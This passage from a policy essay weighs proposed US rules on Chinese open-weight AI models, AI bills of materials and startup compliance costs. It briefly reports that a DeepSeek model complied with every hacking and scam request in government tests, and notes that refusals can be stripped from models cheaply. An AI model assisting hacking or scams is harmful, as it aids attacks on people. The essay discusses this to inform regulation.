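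The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, create an American open-weight programme, and set a standard for recording where a model came from (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, 2026). They also propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product. In September, Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

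These proposals would mainly affect the companies that use the models, because Congress has little power over the developers in China. A startup that wanted government contracts would have to choose another model, but a startup selling companion chatbots to teenagers would not. The restrictions also depend on where a model comes from rather than on what it will do, so a contractor could comply by switching to an American open-weight model with its refusals removed.

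The list of components would do more for safeguards. It would help a regulator find every product built on a model with a known problem, and if toy companies had to publish one, parents could find out whose model their child was talking to. But the House Homeland Security Committee itself points out that a company can download a model, rename it and pass it on inside another product without saying where it came from, and such a company could also lie on the list.

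An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a boycott of Chinese models would be hard to enforce and recommends testing all models before release for agreed dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. Another, in Just Security, recommends building up evidence about the Chinese models while the United States acts directly against their developers. It notes that in government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. If a ban pushed startups away from these models, some would rent closed American ones and come under those suppliers' rules. Others, whose products were already harmless, would pay more for a worse model with no gain in safety.

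### Whether the rules protect large companies

Startups often object, as their lobbyists did over SB 1119, that compliance costs hurt small firms most and so protect the large companies that the rules are meant to restrain. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at the conference where Fiefia spoke that inconsistent state laws burden smaller businesses most and could make some services leave a state. He pointed out that some laws require a company to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data it could use to do so.

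Conflicts like that are a good argument for one national rule, but that rule could be strict. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest protections in state law. The cost of compliance is a weak argument against SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act, since their main duties don't apply to small firms. A new company that trains its own frontier models could eventually cross the thresholds, but by then it would have spent a very large sum on computing power.

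But those thresholds let small firms avoid safety requirements as well as paperwork, and a startup with five employees can remove a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars. Lawmakers could excuse such a firm from publishing frameworks and hiring auditors while still forbidding it to do specific harmful things, as the EU does with fake nudes. A firm whose product never handles pictures of people would spend little to comply with that ban. An honest photo-editing startup would need a filter, which its supplier could provide to all its customers for less than each would spend building its own. The law would also have to require the supplier to provide one, because a rule on app builders alone can lead the supplier to do less about safety, as Laufer and colleagues found.
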